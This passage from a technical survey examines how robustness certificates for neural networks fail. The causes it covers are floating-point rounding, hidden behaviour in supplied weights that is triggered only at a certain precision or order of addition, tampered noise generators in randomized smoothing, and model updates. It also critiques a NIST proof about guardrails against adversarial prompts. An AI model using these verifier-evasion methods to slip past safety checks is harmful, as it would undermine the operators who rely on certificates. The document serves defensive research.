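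*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) examines rounding errors in the calculation of certificates. For a linear classifier, the certified radius is exact in theory, but rounding can make the computed radius slightly too large. Adversarial examples may then exist in the thin shell between the true radius and the computed one. Jin and colleagues searched this shell for randomly generated linear classifiers. They found an adversarial example in up to about half of cases when they measured the perturbation's size with ordinary rounded arithmetic, and in about 5% when they used a guaranteed upper limit on its size.

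Jin and colleagues found the same problem in small neural networks. They found an adversarial example for each of 9,671 images of handwritten digits, then used a verifier to check whether the network was robust up to that example's distance. The verifier wrongly certified the network as robust for 1,531 images, or 16%. Their search also succeeded up to 21% of the time against smoothing certificates on digits, although the stated failure probability was 0.1%.

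These rates overstate the practical danger, because the excess radius is usually tiny. In one example it appeared in the thirteenth decimal place, which gives an attacker almost no advantage. But the error has no fixed limit. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with very large input values for which the rounding error in the radius reached the thousands. They also showed that subtracting a fixed safety margin, such as 0.1, does not always make a radius sound.

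They recommend interval arithmetic instead. The program replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain the exact value, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up at every step. It then reports the lower end of the radius's range as the certified radius. On the random linear classifiers, this reduced their attack's success rate to zero.

### Rounding in the network

Even a carefully calculated radius can be wrong if the network itself rounds. Murray tested a certifier for Lipschitz networks that computes with exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness. Murray found counterexamples on three ordinary image networks, although such certificates are conservative and their slack might have absorbed the network's rounding errors. The counterexamples occurred only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, the search found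 no certified test image with a differently classified image nearby.

Certificates are less reliable if an attacker supplies the weights. Murray built networks in which very large numbers cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors when the network runs. The Lipschitz constants don't change, so the certifier can't distinguish these networks from harmless ones. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at the standard radius. For 24 of these (0.25%), a search found another image within the radius that the running network classified differently. The share was 2.5% on a set of clothing images and 7.9% on CIFAR-10. The search can miss counterexamples, so the true shares may be higher.

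Rounding errors are less of a problem for smoothing because its theorem allows any base classifier, including a network that makes such errors, as long as the same system computes the certificate and the prediction. But the noisy copies of the input are also rounded, so their distribution is only approximately Gaussian.

### Execution order

The result of a floating-point sum also depends on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, while 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 gives 1. The order varies with the processor, the software library and the number of images processed together. On parallel hardware it can vary from one run to the next.

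In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed system can produce. To test the difference, they gave digit classifiers hidden behaviour that appeared only at a certain numerical precision or order of addition. With the same library on a graphics card, one of these networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in batches of ten, but 0.11% one at a time.

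Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations and found that none was practically sound. All the verifiers detected the easiest planted behaviour but missed the one triggered by precision. They also missed a behaviour that only a few orders of addition can trigger, though it did not appear in any of the eight environments where the researchers ran the network.

These attacks require control over the weights before deployment, so they mainly threaten operators who get a model from a supplier they can't trust. Murray's results suggest that rounding in 32-bit arithmetic rarely matters at ordinary radii if the operator trained the network. However, that evidence comes from three small networks and a search that may have missed failures.

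### Remedies for rounding and their costs

Murray's remedy is to subtract a limit on the rounding errors from the margin. The certifier approves an input at radius ε if, for every rival class,

m − L · ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

Here m is the lead over the rival as the running network computes it, and L is the Lipschitz constant of that lead in exact arithmetic. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the lead at the received input, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within ε. Because L applies only in exact arithmetic, the proof needs E₁ to relate the computed lead to the exact lead at the received input, and E₂ to relate the exact lead to the computed one at the perturbed input. A lead of 0.6, with L = 1 and ε = 0.5, leaves a margin of 0.1 for rounding error. The certifier approves the input if E₁ + E₂ is 0.02 and refuses it if the sum is 0.15.

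The limits hold for any order of addition, so they also cover the variation that Szász and colleagues exploited, if the certifier assumes the right number format. But they can be much larger than the actual errors. Before deployment, an operator can tighten them by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the difference. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that were both correctly classified and certified in Murray's tests. HIGGS is a set of particle-physics measurements, and its radius is in rescaled units.

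| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding limited | Rounding limited, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Clothing images, 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS, 0.1 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |

The loss is large on CIFAR-10 because the rounding limit grows with the length of the input vector, and these images have vectors about 207 times as long as the radius. A network with the same architecture lost less than one percentage point on a character-recognition task, where the input is 35 times as long as the radius. Without the extra measurements, computing each certificate took between 2 and 8 milliseconds on a laptop.

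This remedy does not yet extend to the largest certified models. Murray's networks are simple, fully connected ones with at most twelve hidden layers, while LipNeXt has up to two billion parameters. The certifier also approved no inputs in 16-bit arithmetic, and specialised AI hardware often favours 16-bit or even 8-bit formats (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*).

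Szász and colleagues suggest running the network in a deterministic environment and having the verifier use the same precision and order of operations. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which makes rounding errors easier to limit. *TAO* (2025) notes that software for exactly reproducible results slows networks down and takes considerable engineering. The paper instead proposes accepting any result within a set tolerance for each operation. But part of that tolerance comes from measured errors, so the tolerance can't support a certificate that holds with certainty.

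An operator could in principle avoid the gap between model and software by verifying the program itself. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the problems and a wrong one on 3%. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, so this approach is not ready for deployed classifiers.

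### Faulty random numbers

Smoothing also depends on the program that generates its noise. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(pA), where σ is the intended standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the actual standard deviation is s and the decision boundary is flat, at distance D. Then pA is Φ(D/s), and the procedure reports a radius of D · σ/s. If the noise is half as strong as intended, the reported radius is twice the true distance. Taking more samples does not correct the error, because every sample has the same fault.

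Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, showed that an attacker could cause such errors on purpose. They first replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from another distribution, which distorted the results but was fairly easy to detect. They then altered one bit in every 64 in the random-number generator, which made the procedure overstate or understate robustness by up to 81 times. The altered generator still passed the randomness tests recommended by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) at their default settings.

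The attack requires access to the software or hardware that produces the noise, but random number generators have been compromised before. From 2006 to 2013, an official standard included a generator with a hidden weakness introduced by the US National Security Agency, and a widely used cryptography library made it the default.

Dahiya and colleagues want NIST to update its randomness tests to suit machine learning. Operators can also test the noise as it is actually used by running the full smoothing procedure on a two-class linear classifier, for which the true distance to the boundary is known. A reported radius clearly above that distance reveals a fault. Passing this test would not rule out more careful tampering.

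The noise must also be unpredictable to the attacker, as the section on failure probabilities explained. The default random number generators in NumPy and PyTorch were not designed for this, and PyTorch's generator uses a cipher deliberately weakened for speed. Cryptographic generators are better because they typically combine a physical source of randomness with a computed one, so an attacker can predict the output only if both fail.

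### Changes after certification

A certificate applies to one version of a system, but operators retrain models, compress them, switch hardware and change how inputs are prepared. Jin and colleagues cite evidence that verification methods for floating-point networks don't necessarily work once the network has been quantised, meaning converted to lower-precision numbers.

The work needed after a model update depends on the type of guarantee. A Lipschitz certificate needs new constants, which took between 5 seconds and about 3 minutes to compute for Murray's networks. Smoothing tests the current network on every query, so its certificates update automatically. ProxC needs a new threshold, and RRISE needs a new surrogate. Both also lose their guarantee if the inputs change while the model stays the same.

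Preprocessing can change what a certified radius means. Many image classifiers subtract an average from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, this step multiplies all distances by four, so a radius of 0.5 measured after preprocessing is only 0.125 on the original image. An operator should therefore certify the whole system, starting from the raw input.

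### NIST's result on fixed guardrails

In June 2026, NIST announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the filters and rules that block forbidden requests to an AI system. The proof, by NIST scientist Vassilev (2025) in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement.

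Vassilev assumes that a policy defines a set of forbidden prompts. This set is infinite because prompts can have any length, and adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt produces a longer forbidden prompt. A checker receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. The theorem is that for every checker, there is a true statement it will not accept with any proof.

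1. For a forbidden prompt x and a number n, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
2. There are finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Write a program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts such a statement, and then outputs that prompt.
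4. This program has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and a fixed amount of other code. For large n, its total length is below n.
5. If the program ever produced a prompt x, a program shorter than n bits would have output x, and the accepted statement would be false. So the checker never accepts any statement of this kind.

For example, if n is a million and the fixed code takes 10,000 bits, the program is about 10,020 bits long.

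Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the theorem. The statement that the checker can't confirm is about program length, while a guardrail has to decide whether to block a prompt. For example, if a policy forbids every prompt containing a certain word, the set of forbidden prompts is infinite and the theorem applies, yet a one-line filter blocks them all. As written, step 3 also needs a program that recognises forbidden prompts, and that program could itself serve as the guardrail.

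Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. Such a system has a finite number of possible prompts, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would be a perfect guardrail. As Vassilev says, nobody could compile or test such a list, but this is because the list would be too long, not because a perfect guardrail is logically impossible.

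Other impossibility results address the decision to block more directly. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail that decides whether a computer may run a given program. It proves that, for any dangerous behaviour, no algorithm can block every program that has it and allow all the others, unless all programs have it or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no verifier of a sufficiently general system can at once be infallible, approve everything safe, and finish in a reasonable time.

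Robustness certificates are compatible with these limits because they don't have to cover every robust input, and because each concerns only one network and a bounded set of changes. For common networks, a computer can in principle always determine whether any change in that set alters the decision, although this can take impractically long. A proof that changing up to three words won't alter a classifier's decision therefore remains valid whatever is true of prompts in general, but it doesn't cover a prompt that differs by more than three words, such as a paraphrase.

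Vassilev advises organisations to keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against them, and plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. This advice doesn't depend on the theorem, and the long record of broken defences supports it better than the proof does. Certificates could make the search more efficient, because testers can skip the input changes a certificate already covers. But every update to a guardrail creates a new classifier, and its certificates have to be computed again.

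### Use in practice

The evidence on whether organisations use certificates is thin and partly contradictory. Dahiya and colleagues describe smoothing as heavily used in practice but give no example. Two years later, Cullen and colleagues wrote that research projects on certification had remained at low technology readiness levels. Zargarbashi and colleagues consider smoothing often too computationally demanding to deploy, because each input requires thousands of network runs. None of the three groups supports its statement with a count of deployed systems or a case in which a certificate stopped a real attack.

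Cullen and colleagues see several practical obstacles. Researchers test certificates mostly on standard image sets such as MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which may not resemble an operator's data. A radius of 2 also means little until the operator knows whether other clean inputs lie within that distance. Comparisons between methods rarely report time, memory and potential for parallel computation together. The annual verification competition runs tools on shared problems and prescribed hardware, but it leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz networks.

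Certificates have no obvious place in existing standards. Cullen and colleagues discuss the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001:2022 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, both of which treat security as continuous monitoring and assessment of risk. They do not settle how a certified radius should fit into that process. They suggest that keeping a record of certificates may be enough for a small organisation to satisfy an auditor. They also recommend building shared, open software that outsiders can audit, and cite as a model OpenDP, a project that checks both the code and the proofs of its privacy tools.
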